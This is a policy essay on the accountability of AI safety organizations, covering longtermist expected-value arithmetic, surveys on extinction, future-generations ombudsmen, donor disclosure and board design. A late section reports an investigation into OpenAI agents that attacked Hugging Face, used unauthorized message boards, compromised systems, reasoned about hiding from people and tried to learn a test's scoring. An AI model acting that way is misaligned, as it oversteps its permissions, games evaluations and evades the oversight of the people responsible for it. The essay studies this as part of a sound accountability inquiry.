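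But the thin claim covers extinction only partly. If AI kills everyone in 2045, it will have wronged the girl born in 2040, but the people who would have been born in 2150 will never exist to find the world unlivable. To count each of their missing lives as a loss, an organization has to assume that creating additional happy people is good, and not only improving the lives of people who will exist anyway. The thick claim also requires that these gains add up without limit and that future lives will be good on the whole. Someone might take a position in between, such as wanting humanity to continue because she values its art and science, without thinking that twice as many people would be twice as good.

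Safety organizations don't need the thick claim for most of what they ask, because the interests of people alive today are reason enough to prevent extinction. None of the four public statements examined earlier depends on counting future lives.

The thick claim has been more important to some of the people who funded the field. Cremer and Kemp find that "The Most Important Century," a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, strongly echoes the techno-utopian approach they criticize. To find out which claim an organization relies on, an official can ask whether it would still want a measure if only the living and their children counted. If so, the official can assess the measure without settling any of these philosophical questions.

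### The arithmetic of future lives

The best-known argument from the thick claim is a calculation in Nick Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there would be 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) future lives. This is one of the lower estimates. Cremer and Kemp cite another of Bostrom's estimates, 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives if our descendants settle much of the universe.

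The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of one in a hundred million, or 10⁻⁸. The expected value of reducing the risk of extinction by that amount is therefore:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

On this reasoning, reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, or a hundred times as much as a vaccination program that is certain to save a million children. A reduction of 80 millionths of a percentage point would be worth eight billion lives, about as many as there are people alive. A representative who reasons this way can outweigh any living constituency, even everyone on Earth, by citing a change in risk that nobody could detect and that she probably estimated herself.

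If only the living count, the same one-in-a-hundred-million reduction is worth 80 lives, which a legislator could compare with other ways of saving 80 people. A reduction of one percentage point would be worth 80 million lives, which would justify a great deal of spending and regulation. So an organization with good evidence that it can greatly reduce a large risk can make its case without counting future people. Counting them matters most when the reduction is tiny or the evidence for it is weak.

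Defenders of the calculation can fairly say that a large number isn't wrong just because it is inconvenient. If one future life matters, a million should matter more. But the calculation also depends on the probability, which is much harder to defend. In Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objects that estimates of the risk from advanced AI are personal judgments about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter, but they also deny that human rights and dignity are quantities that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

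We may not even know whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. A pause in AI development might make a runaway AI system slightly less likely, but it might delay AI tools that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. If each effect changes the probability of catastrophe by around one in a hundred million, nobody can tell which is larger. Supporters and opponents of the pause could still each claim that their position would save a hundred million lives in expectation.

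Many longtermists accept limits on this kind of reasoning. Bostrom described his principle of giving priority to existential risk as a rule of thumb, because people also have other moral aims. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord warned people who work on these risks not to feel licensed to do whatever it takes. These limits are sincere, but they depend on the organization restraining itself, and a legislator can't easily check that it will.

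In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that democratic governments shouldn't base policy on the strong longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which mainly counts benefits to living citizens. They think this would still justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes, and would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. Their figures depend on disputed estimates of the risk, but a government economist could substitute her own and see whether the conclusion held.

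Even if an organization correctly calculated which policy would do the most good, that alone wouldn't give it the right to impose that policy. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* observes that longtermists often argue from beneficence, or doing good, while political philosophers pay more attention to justice and legitimacy.

### How living people judge extinction

Surveys can test whether living people agree with the thick claim, though they can't reveal what future people want. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a set of experiments with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked whether the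 step from no catastrophe to 80 percent was worse than the step from 80 percent to everyone.

Someone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic should think the step from 80 percent of people dying to everyone dying is much worse, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a billion years. In the basic version of the question, only about a quarter of participants agreed. The share rose to just under half when the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, and to about half when the researchers prompted participants to consider the long-term consequences. When the researchers told participants that the survivors' descendants would live in a utopia, about three-quarters agreed.

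Most people evidently think extinction is terrible mainly because of the people it would kill. They care more about the lost future if they expect it to be very good, so an organization that describes such a future is likely to get more support for the thick claim. The prompts may also have led people to notice something important they had overlooked, so the lower figure isn't necessarily their considered view.

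Later research gives the thick claim some support. In 2022, Caviola and other colleagues found in nine experiments with 5,776 participants that people generally thought it was good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. But someone can be glad that a happy child is born without thinking that enough such births would outweigh the lives of everyone now alive.

Matthew Coleman and colleagues asked more directly about priorities, in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The typical American put the chance of extinction in the next century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to be about 30 percent before preventing it became the highest priority. These answers support treating extinction as one serious problem among several. An organization that wants it to override all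 the others can't say the public agrees.

### Public offices for future generations

A few governments have created offices to look after future people, and two of the best known are in Wales and Hungary. Wales created its Future Generations Commissioner through a 2015 law. Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008, but a 2012 reorganization made the post a deputy to the country's general ombudsman.

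| | Wales | Hungary, 2008–2011 | Hungary, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the officeholder | Ministers, after consulting a committee of the Welsh parliament | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote | Parliament, by a two-thirds vote, from the general ombudsman's nominee |
| Term | Seven years | Six years | Six years |
| Main powers | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations | Investigated complaints and could seek to halt environmentally harmful decisions | Advises the general ombudsman and proposes action |
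| Review | Reports to the Welsh parliament; public audit of accounts | Reported to parliament | Works under the general ombudsman, who reports to parliament |

The Welsh commissioner can make formal recommendations after a review but can't block anything. The public body concerned must publish a response and take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to deal with the problem. The commissioner can also influence bigger decisions. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport. The Welsh first minister canceled it in 2019 because of its cost and environmental impact, though he could legally have built it over her objections.

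Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, argue that an ombudsman's inability to punish or compel anyone is an advantage because it makes the office easier for parliaments and governments to accept and more compatible with democracy, without making it useless. González-Ricoy, in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, discusses stronger measures, such as transferring authority from elected politicians to independent bodies. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be closer to such a transfer, so they would need a stronger justification than an office that only gives advice.

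No future person chose the Welsh commissioner either. The commissioner's authority comes from living citizens, whose elected representatives defined the job in law and can change or abolish it. A self-appointed nonprofit chooses its own mission and leaders, and nobody outside it has to respond to its recommendations. If it published the same advice as the commissioner, a Welsh council could reject it without giving a reason.

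Elected politicians can also weaken a public office when it becomes inconvenient. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had less independence after 2012. A parliament would find it harder to weaken a nonprofit this way, so a safety organization may be freer to criticize a government than an official guardian of the future. But the organization would still depend on its donors, who can withdraw support without a vote.

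## What accountability the organizations could offer

A donor who withdraws support holds a safety organization to account, though not necessarily for anything the public cares about. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) stresses that the people who judge and penalize an actor must have a recognized right to do so.

The two political scientists looked for relationships like this in world politics, which has no electorate, and identified seven accountability mechanisms. Most of these already apply to safety organizations in some form.

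| Mechanism | Who does the judging | What is at stake | Among safety organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Managers | A staff member's job | The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman after clips of his remarks surfaced |
| Supervisory | An outside body with authority over the organization | Office, or freedom to act | Rare, because activists started most of these groups themselves |
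| Fiscal | Donors | The budget | PauseAI US ran short of money in 2024 |
| Legal | Courts and tax authorities | Penalties or charity status | PauseAI must meet Dutch rules to remain a charity |
| Market | Donors or clients who can go elsewhere | Gifts and work | AI developers choose which evaluators to let in |
| Peer | Similar organizations | Cooperation | PauseAI cut ties with PauseAI US |
| Reputational | The press and the wider public | Trust | Humans First faced questions about who paid for it |

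### Who can punish them now

Donors have the most power over these organizations. Elmore (2024), in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, told potential supporters that PauseAI US, the group she founded, had received nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, after several earlier grants. It had only enough money to last until the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the group in May 2026. A donor has less power over a group that can get money elsewhere.

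According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI must serve the public interest, spend its money on its mission and publish certain information to keep its charity status. Tax inspectors can check whether the foundation spent its money on protests, but they have no reason to assess whether a halt to AI training would benefit the Dutch public.

Peers know more about what a group is doing, but they judge it by the movement's own norms. PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US, a separate organization, saying that attacks on people's character violated its commitment to nonviolence and wouldn't win over the people it hoped to persuade. Some commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* supported the split, while others replied that people must be free to judge the character of anyone who endangers them. One commenter claimed that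 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had refused to fund advocacy, and that this had made PauseAI anxious about upsetting donors. If this unverified claim is true, a donor's opinion helped decide what looked like a dispute between peers.

The organizations answer least to the public. Grant and Keohane observed in 2005 that few nonprofits had clear procedures for answering to anyone except their contributors and members, "quite a small set of people." They thought this mattered less for nonprofits than for governments, because nonprofits can't coerce anyone, but that it would matter more as nonprofits grew stronger. An evaluator working inside Anthropic has more power than most nonprofits had in 2005, so by their reasoning its accountability to the public matters more.

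Companies aren't obviously more accountable than nonprofits. Grant and Keohane cite a 2003 comparison of seven nonprofits, six firms and five international bodies that found no significant difference in overall accountability among the three types. Shareholders can punish a firm's managers, but they have little reason to object when the firm profits at other people's expense.

Accountability in this sense always comes after the fact, which is a further difficulty when the risk is catastrophic. If a safety organization plays down a danger that turns out to be real, there may be no survivors to hold it accountable. If it exaggerates the danger and governments halt AI development, people may never learn which medical treatments they missed. Outsiders therefore have to judge these organizations mainly on conduct they can check now.

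### Disclosing donors and limiting their share

An organization can start by publishing who funds it. The list in Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the date, amount, and sometimes the purpose of every donation of $70,000 or more. Anyone can see that Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026 and that its gifts for the year total about $26.1 million. PauseAI also refers readers to a page about its funding.

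The Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* are in the German parliament's lobby register, so a legislature can collect such records itself instead of relying on organizations to volunteer them. The accounts show net assets of $5.1 million at the end of 2024, up from $1.2 million a year earlier, and $286,738 owed to related parties. An official who wants to fully understand the institute's finances may also need those parties' accounts.

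Disclosing all its donors can cost a group money. PauseAI UK lets donors stay anonymous to the public because much of the funding available to it comes only on that condition. Its director, Joseph Miller, says that a donor who works at an AI company may fear retaliation from her employer, and that a donor who also supports political candidates may not want industry super PACs to target those candidates.

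As a compromise, PauseAI UK collects the information privately. Anyone who gives more than £10,000 has to say where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the gift. The group applies similar checks to advisers who recommend it to donors, which is sensible because a few advisers influence so much of the field's money. But outsiders have to trust that the board asks the questions and acts on the answers. Miller admits he would prefer fully public accounts.

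Staff and directors should disclose their investments too. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from governments and AI companies, and it names Anthropic specifically. One of its five directors, Jaan Tallinn, has donated to the institute and was an early investor in Anthropic. The institute says he follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors and that no other donor influences its positions. Its largest donor by far, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, isn't on the board. An official judging Tallinn's position would want to know which AI shares he holds today, because a ban on corporate donations doesn't cover a director's own investments. Publishing these details would intrude on people's privacy, and some would probably turn down a job over it.

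A ceiling on any one donor's share does more than disclosure, because it makes the organization less dependent on that donor. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees already want something like this, and Coefficient has occasionally matched other donors' gifts dollar for dollar to help them. But a strict ceiling would have been expensive. If every organization had refused to take more than half its money from Coefficient in 2025, and the other funders on Manifund's list had still given their $164 million, Coefficient could have given at most the same amount. The field would have received at most $328 million instead of $573 million.

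If the 2026 forecasts are right, the same rule would cost the field only about 8 percent of its money. But much of the improvement is due to the OpenAI Foundation's expected grants, so some organizations would meet the ceiling by taking money that comes from a company they might have to criticize.

### Keeping a distance from developers

In an undated policy, GovAI, a research organization that studies how to govern AI, asks staff and affiliates to recuse themselves from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. At the time, Allan Dafoe chaired GovAI's advisory board and also headed long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged that such dual roles need careful attention.

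A recusal rule takes little effort to adopt and works well for a single vote. It has less effect on the months before the vote, when researchers choose what to study and may prefer not to embarrass a chair they like. GovAI's chair could leave the room during a discussion of DeepMind, but everyone would still know that he worked there.

Cooling-off rules make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it examines. A 2002 US law set such a rule for financial auditors. An accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked for that firm on the company's audit within the previous year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would reduce their temptation to go easy on a future employer.

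A waiting period would also shrink a small pool of experts, because many of the people who best understand how a laboratory works have worked in one. A long one might leave evaluators with honest staff who don't know where to look for problems. The rule would probably need to be stricter for people leaving an evaluator for a developer than for people moving the other way, since evaluators need former insiders' knowledge and can keep them off reviews of their old employers.

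### Publishing reasoning and admitting mistakes

In 1995, the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned to stop Shell from sinking the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea. Greenpeace alleged that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell had estimated. Grant and Keohane recount that the campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation, and that Greenpeace then had to admit it had greatly overestimated the amount. An independent marine certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figures.

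Greenpeace was held to account for its error because someone could inspect the installation and measure the oil. If a safety organization puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent when 2 percent would be more reasonable, no inspection can show that it is wrong. But the organization can publish its reasoning step by step, along with forecasts that others can check within a year or two, such as that a new model will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by a certain date. If it keeps getting such forecasts wrong in the same direction, readers have a reason to discount its larger warnings.

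The work takes time, and opponents will quote every correction. An organization could protect its record by making only safe predictions. Even an excellent short-term record is weak evidence that it judges extinction risk well. Still, explaining decisions is worthwhile. PauseAI records its significant decisions, who made them and why, on the principle that "if it's not written down, it doesn't exist." However, it keeps the records in an internal system, so they help its staff more than they help legislators.

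### What happened when aid charities tried a shared code

Outside reviewers can check whether an organization keeps its promises. Large charities have tried this together since 2006, when Amnesty International, Greenpeace, Oxfam and eight others adopted the INGO (international nongovernmental organization) Accountability Charter. The body that runs it renamed itself Accountable Now in 2016.

*The Regulation of International NGOS* (Crack, 2017) examined whether the Charter worked. At the time, members reported each year on 36 facts about themselves and 20 measures of performance. An independent panel reviewed the reports and published its feedback, and the Charter could expel members that broke its commitments. Annual fees ranged from €1,000 for the smallest charities to €25,000 for those with incomes above €1 billion.

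Crack interviewed 26 people in 2014. Ten had helped run the Charter, and the other 16 worked for 11 of its 18 full members. Thirteen of those 16 said their organizations had joined partly to fend off criticism. An interviewee from Amnesty said Amnesty could point to its membership when governments questioned its legitimacy.

Some conduct did change. One charity set up an anonymous system for whistleblowers within two years of the panel's feedback, and the interviewee thought it would have waited longer without it. The Charter began to require every member to have a complaints procedure. Several non-environmental charities took steps to cut their emissions, some with advice from Greenpeace. Thirteen of the 16 said learning from other members was among the main benefits.

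The evidence is limited because all the interviewees had a stake in the Charter, and Crack warns that they may have wanted to appear committed to high standards. Even so, three of them doubted that the feedback had led to any meaningful change in their organizations. Crack checked the interviewees' claims against documents, but had no similar charities outside the Charter for comparison.

Interviewees complained most that the reports had few readers. Outsiders rarely opened them, and no major donor required membership. "If only four people have read this, does this even remotely mean accountability?" one asked. Several said little would change unless senior leaders cared. The *Survey on the Excellence of CSO Accountability* (2016), a study for the Charter itself, reached the same conclusion.

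The code also suited aid charities better than campaigners. A charity that digs a well can ask the people who use it whether it works. Campaigners told Crack that much of the discussion was irrelevant to them. She notes that groups claiming to act for those who can't speak, such as animals or future generations, find it especially hard to say whom they answer to. The *INGO Charter* (2021) nonetheless commits members to being accountable to peoples "including future generations."

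Accountable Now has since made its reporting framework optional, after members said it no longer fitted their resources or other reporting duties. Members can now send the panel existing policies and documents instead. This is less wasteful and may help the panel give more useful advice. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to compare members, a weakness to be expected when members pay for the code and can leave it.

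Safety organizations could copy the parts that worked, such as the complaints procedure and the published feedback. They would also need to make sure someone reads what they publish. A regulator could ensure this by requiring a recent outside review from any organization that applies for a public role, since at least one person with power over the decision would then have to read it.

### Giving outsiders seats or votes

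Giving board seats to people from affected groups might let the public change an organization's positions, which none of the measures above would do. Federally funded community health centers in the United States, for example, generally have to give patients a majority of their board seats, so patients have enough votes to dismiss a center's director.

A safety organization can't copy this exactly, because its work affects everyone rather than a specific group of patients. It could still reserve seats for people who would be harmed by its mistakes, such as people with illnesses that AI research might help to cure, or workers whom AI already harms. These members would need time to learn the subject, and decisions would take longer. The main danger is that the organization would choose people who are likely to agree with it. It could avoid this by letting a patients' association or a union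 choose them.

PauseAI UK shows how easily a board can fall short of this. Miller describes the board's members as trustworthy representatives of the constituency the group claims to speak for. The four members are the founder of PauseAI, an AI alignment researcher, an author who chairs a futurist society, and Miller himself. All are long-standing PauseAI members, and only Miller has ever received pay from the UK group. They may protect the group's mission well, but a nurse or a truck driver who disagreed with that mission would have nobody on the board to represent them.

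Members have more direct control when they pay dues and elect the leaders, as they do at the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. In 2004, candidates who wanted the club to campaign against immigration ran for its board, and the members rejected them by a wide margin. Members can thus use elections to protect a group's purpose, but anyone who can recruit enough new members can also try to change it.

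PauseAI calls itself an "international citizens' movement" and objects to a few developers making decisions "behind closed doors." Its volunteers have little formal power. According to its March 2026 description of its structure, three paid executives set strategy, and a board approves the strategy, the budget and major structural changes. Experienced volunteers can join an advisory council by invitation, where they can argue against a decision before the executives make it but must respect it afterward. PauseAI mentions no vote for ordinary volunteers, although local chapters often have their own legal entities and may do things differently. The international body is a foundation, and Dutch law doesn't allow foundations to have members, so to give volunteers a vote it would have to set up an association or write voting rights into its statutes.

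Deciding what a protest group demands is a much smaller power than deciding whether to build superintelligence, so the comparison with AI companies is only partly apt. But a legislator who hears that PauseAI speaks for its volunteers should know that those volunteers can leave but can't outvote its leaders.

Member elections would also leave out most of the people affected. People join a safety group because they already worry about AI, so their votes would move power from donors to committed supporters. An organization could put its demands to a panel of randomly chosen citizens, who would at least not be there because they agreed with it.

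### What the movement's own reformers asked for

Several of these ideas have circulated among effective altruists for years. In her forum post about *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer called for the movement to break up its big funding bodies and rely less on technology billionaires. She also called for protection for whistleblowers, money for critics, researchers from more disciplines, and openness about funding decisions and a private forum of the movement's leaders. She wanted "bottom-up control" over how funders distribute their money.

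In January 2023, about ten anonymous effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a critique of more than 20,000 words. They had begun it before Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. They argued that the movement welcomed small technical criticisms but resisted any that threatened its leaders or basic assumptions. They also said that grantmakers looking for "value-aligned" people often meant people who accepted a whole package of views, including longtermism.

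The critics gave the example of an essay entered in a contest for criticism of the movement. It discussed conflicts of interest, including the risks of taking money from people like Bankman-Fried. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the essay won nothing. Although the critics believed that funders were sincere when they promised not to punish dissent, they argued that it would still be rational for an applicant to keep quiet after seeing which projects get money and how close the donors are to the leading researchers. They thought only structural changes could remove that fear.

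The most obvious objection to letting effective altruists vote on grants is that the money belongs to the donors. If a vote could overrule Moskovitz and Tuna, they might give less, and losing half its budget would not help an organization serve the public. It is also unclear who would vote, because nobody has a list of the movement's members. A more serious problem for the public is that the grants would still be controlled by a small group whose values the rest of the public may not share. The reform would be fairer to effective altruists, but it would not make the movement answerable to anyone else.

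The movement has adopted parts of the program. Funders have paid for some criticism, including Transformer's. Money comes from more sources than in 2023, mostly because new rich donors arrived, but nobody has broken up the largest funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's outside evaluators influence its grants but don't make the final decisions. How far organizations now protect whistleblowers is harder to judge, because it depends on how they treat people in private.

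### When the public would rather not hear it

Every form of popular control has a drawback for a group whose value lies partly in saying unpopular things. If voters could elect the heads of safety organizations, the winners might well stop warning about extinction, which ranks low among the public's worries, and campaign about jobs instead. That would be more democratic, but it might be disastrous if the warnings are right.

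Grant and Keohane's account of trustees suggests a partial solution. A judge must answer for how she does her job, but the people who appointed her can't properly punish her for an unwelcome verdict, and she has a duty to resist them when the law requires it. An evaluator could similarly answer to outsiders for whether it follows its published method, declares its interests and corrects its errors, but nobody could dismiss its staff for reporting that a popular model is dangerous.

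This protection is harder to justify for campaigners. A judge applies a law that somebody else made, while a group that demands a global halt to AI training is proposing one, so it can't claim a judge's independence for its view of what other people should give up. The group doesn't need public support to argue its case, because a free society lets unpopular groups speak, but it does need that support if it claims to have it.

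Some organizations do both advocacy and research. They could let members vote on what the organization demands but give them no say over what its researchers report. Members who dislike a finding could still stop paying dues, just as a donor could stop giving, but a thousand small subscribers are less likely to all quit at once than one large donor is to withdraw.

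## Matching the public role to the evidence

A safety organization needs much less accountability to answer a senator's questions than to cast a binding vote to close a laboratory, because the senator can ignore a bad answer. Inspecting a developer or taking one to court requires a level of accountability between these two. An official can set the requirements for each role according to how much harm the organization could do in it if it were wrong or biased.

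### Four roles in rising order of power

A witness can only persuade, so the bar for testifying should be low. Legislators need to know how the witness knows what he claims and who pays him. They shouldn't turn him away because his organization has a narrow staff, a single donor or no members, since they can hear other people and give each as much weight as they like. But if a group hides its sponsor or invents supporters, they have good reason to exclude it, because it is withholding what they need to judge it. Hearing time is limited, and four witnesses with the same main donor are a poor use of it.

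Few people can check what an inspector or auditor sees, so readers have to take much of it on trust. The most important qualifications are skill, independence from the company and freedom to publish. Popularity is irrelevant, and an inspector who adjusted her findings to suit public opinion would be doing the job badly. Being paid by the company is a weakness that rules can manage, as they do for financial auditors. But an applicant who owns shares in the company or a rival, or who lets the company choose which findings are published, should not be appointed.

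Someone other than the inspector also has to set the standard the inspector applies. By Transformer's reading, the June draft of the FRONTIER Act let verifiers recommend precautions but not make a company comply. If the final law makes their recommendations binding, verifiers will be making decisions for other people and will need the justification that a vote requires.

A group that brings complaints or lawsuits leaves the decision to a regulator or judge. It can still force a company to spend years fighting a weak case, or settle a strong one on terms the public never sees. American pollution law shows how to limit these risks. The Clean Water Act lets citizens, including private groups, enforce government standards by suing a factory that breaks its discharge permit. They must give 60 days' notice and can't go ahead if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court,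 and any civil penalty goes to the Treasury.

Federal courts expect people who sue to show a concrete harm of their own. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that conservation groups could not sue when their members said only that they hoped to return some day to threatened habitats abroad. A safety organization would face a similar difficulty, because a small increase in the risk of extinction affects everyone equally. It would have a stronger case if it sued on behalf of someone already harmed, such as a company that an AI agent has broken into. Officials should ask whether the people the group is suing for agree with the suit and whether a competitor of the defendant is paying for it, and they should disqualify the group if it hid a competitor's funding.

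Anyone who votes on rules that bind other people needs authorization, and those people need some way to remove the voter. A self-appointed organization therefore shouldn't have a vote, however good its record. A legislature can still give a vote to someone who works at one. American boards that approve experiments on people, for example, must include a member with no other connection to the hospital or university. Her authority comes from federal regulations, so she doesn't need to claim that she speaks for patients. An AI researcher in a similar seat should serve as an individual, without taking instructions from her former employer, and public authorities should be able to dismiss her.

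### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an unusually well-documented inspection. OpenAI requested it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that the two organizations would publish the terms of the work along with their findings.

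*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood was on contract to METR. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had got into its systems or whether its planned fixes were any good. OpenAI also chose the dates to be covered, June 26 to July 13, although its agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13.

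OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It supplied about 80 records of individual agents' runs, then about 200 more. The investigators warned in their drafts that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI's check suggested the records covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 records, which the investigators think cover a little over 90 percent of the activity on the agents' main message board. The investigators' best leverage seems to have been that they would otherwise publish how little they had seen.

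They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. This fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

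The AI agents that did most of the reading for the investigation used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI also supplied the documents and the witnesses.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its scope and terms. That was close to a veto, because most of what the investigators had learned was non-public. Their safeguard was a first-page statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report disclosing the removal, and they wrote that OpenAI hadn't. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It commented on drafts for about three weeks, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in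 response.

A footnote in the report is more worrying than any of these terms. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they admit that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thinks OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, according to Fortune (2026). One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on a forum, blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, and wanted access like that of the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if companies won't offer it.

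In September, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Sam Altman in a letter whether OpenAI had given METR and Redwood any data about that site, and whether it had refused them anything.

### The investigators' money and ties

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators needed this access to get through the material, so it wasn't much of a gift. METR's continuing dependence on developers is a bigger problem. Its founder, Beth Barnes, says in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several laboratories also give it free access for research unconnected with any particular evaluation, and a developer that disliked METR's findings could presumably withdraw that access.

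METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR wrote in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that part of the money would help companies and governments run tests. METR also names Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, among its supporters. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

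METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though it was once open to some of them. The ban doesn't cover investors. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Redwood has long received money from Coefficient Giving, and so from Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) records a grant of $5.3 million, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended far more.

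The Stanford Review objected to the investigators' personal histories. It reported that Cotra co-founded an effective altruist group at Berkeley and worked at Coefficient, that Wijk worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and that Greenblatt worked at 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career service. It also reported that Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who once shared a home with Dario Amodei and founded the organization METR grew out of. The Review got at least one other fact about the field wrong, so an official should confirm these claims before relying on them.

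In 2024, METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page disclosed another tie, his financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. Before choosing METR to inspect either company, an official should ask whether Karnofsky still has a role at METR.

The investigators reported that the agents reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. Shared beliefs could have led the investigators to exaggerate the deception, since deceptive AI is what many safety researchers fear most. OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Together, these findings are some evidence that the investigators followed neither their movement nor the company. The evidence is weaker because GPT-5.6 Sol did the search for deception, and the investigators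 suspected that it judged other agents too charitably.

METR also has a conflict of interest unrelated to donors. According to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*, it helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. When METR checks a company against such a policy, it is applying a kind of rule it helped design, so it may be slow to notice if the rule itself is bad.

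### Enough to inspect, but not to vote

METR and Redwood were competent and disclosed their ties, which was enough for the job they did. Few outsiders could have made sense of the material, and the investigators explained what they hadn't seen. The investigation's worst weaknesses came from OpenAI's control over the terms, and an investigation by people with no connection to effective altruism would have had the same ones. An official can use the report as good evidence of how the agents behaved in the week of the attack, but not as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because the investigators had agreed not to assess them.

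To rely on inspections like this every year, a regulator would need honest inspectors, and the company couldn't be free to choose the questions, the dates and the final wording.

None of this would qualify the investigators for a vote. If a board had to decide whether OpenAI could keep running tests like the one that led to the attack, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could help the board estimate the chance of another escape. But they have no special authority to decide whether what OpenAI learns from the tests is worth that risk to Hugging Face and its customers, and disclosing a friendship or a former employer doesn't give them any.

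One of the investigators also published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The writer said this was not the view of the employer or the other investigators. A legislator can treat that opinion as testimony from a well-informed witness, but not as a finding of the investigation.

### Three applicants compared

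The same tests give different results for METR, Encode AI (which lobbies for legislation), and PauseAI (which organizes protests). In the table, "unknown" means the official would have to ask.

| | METR | Encode AI | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it offers | Measurements and investigations | Help with legislation; it was an official sponsor of California's SB 53 | Organized volunteers who want a halt to training the most powerful systems |
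| Technical skill at inspection | Demonstrated | Unknown | Unknown |
| Donors | Many named; each one's share unknown | Include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute; shares unknown | Has a public funding page; shares unknown |
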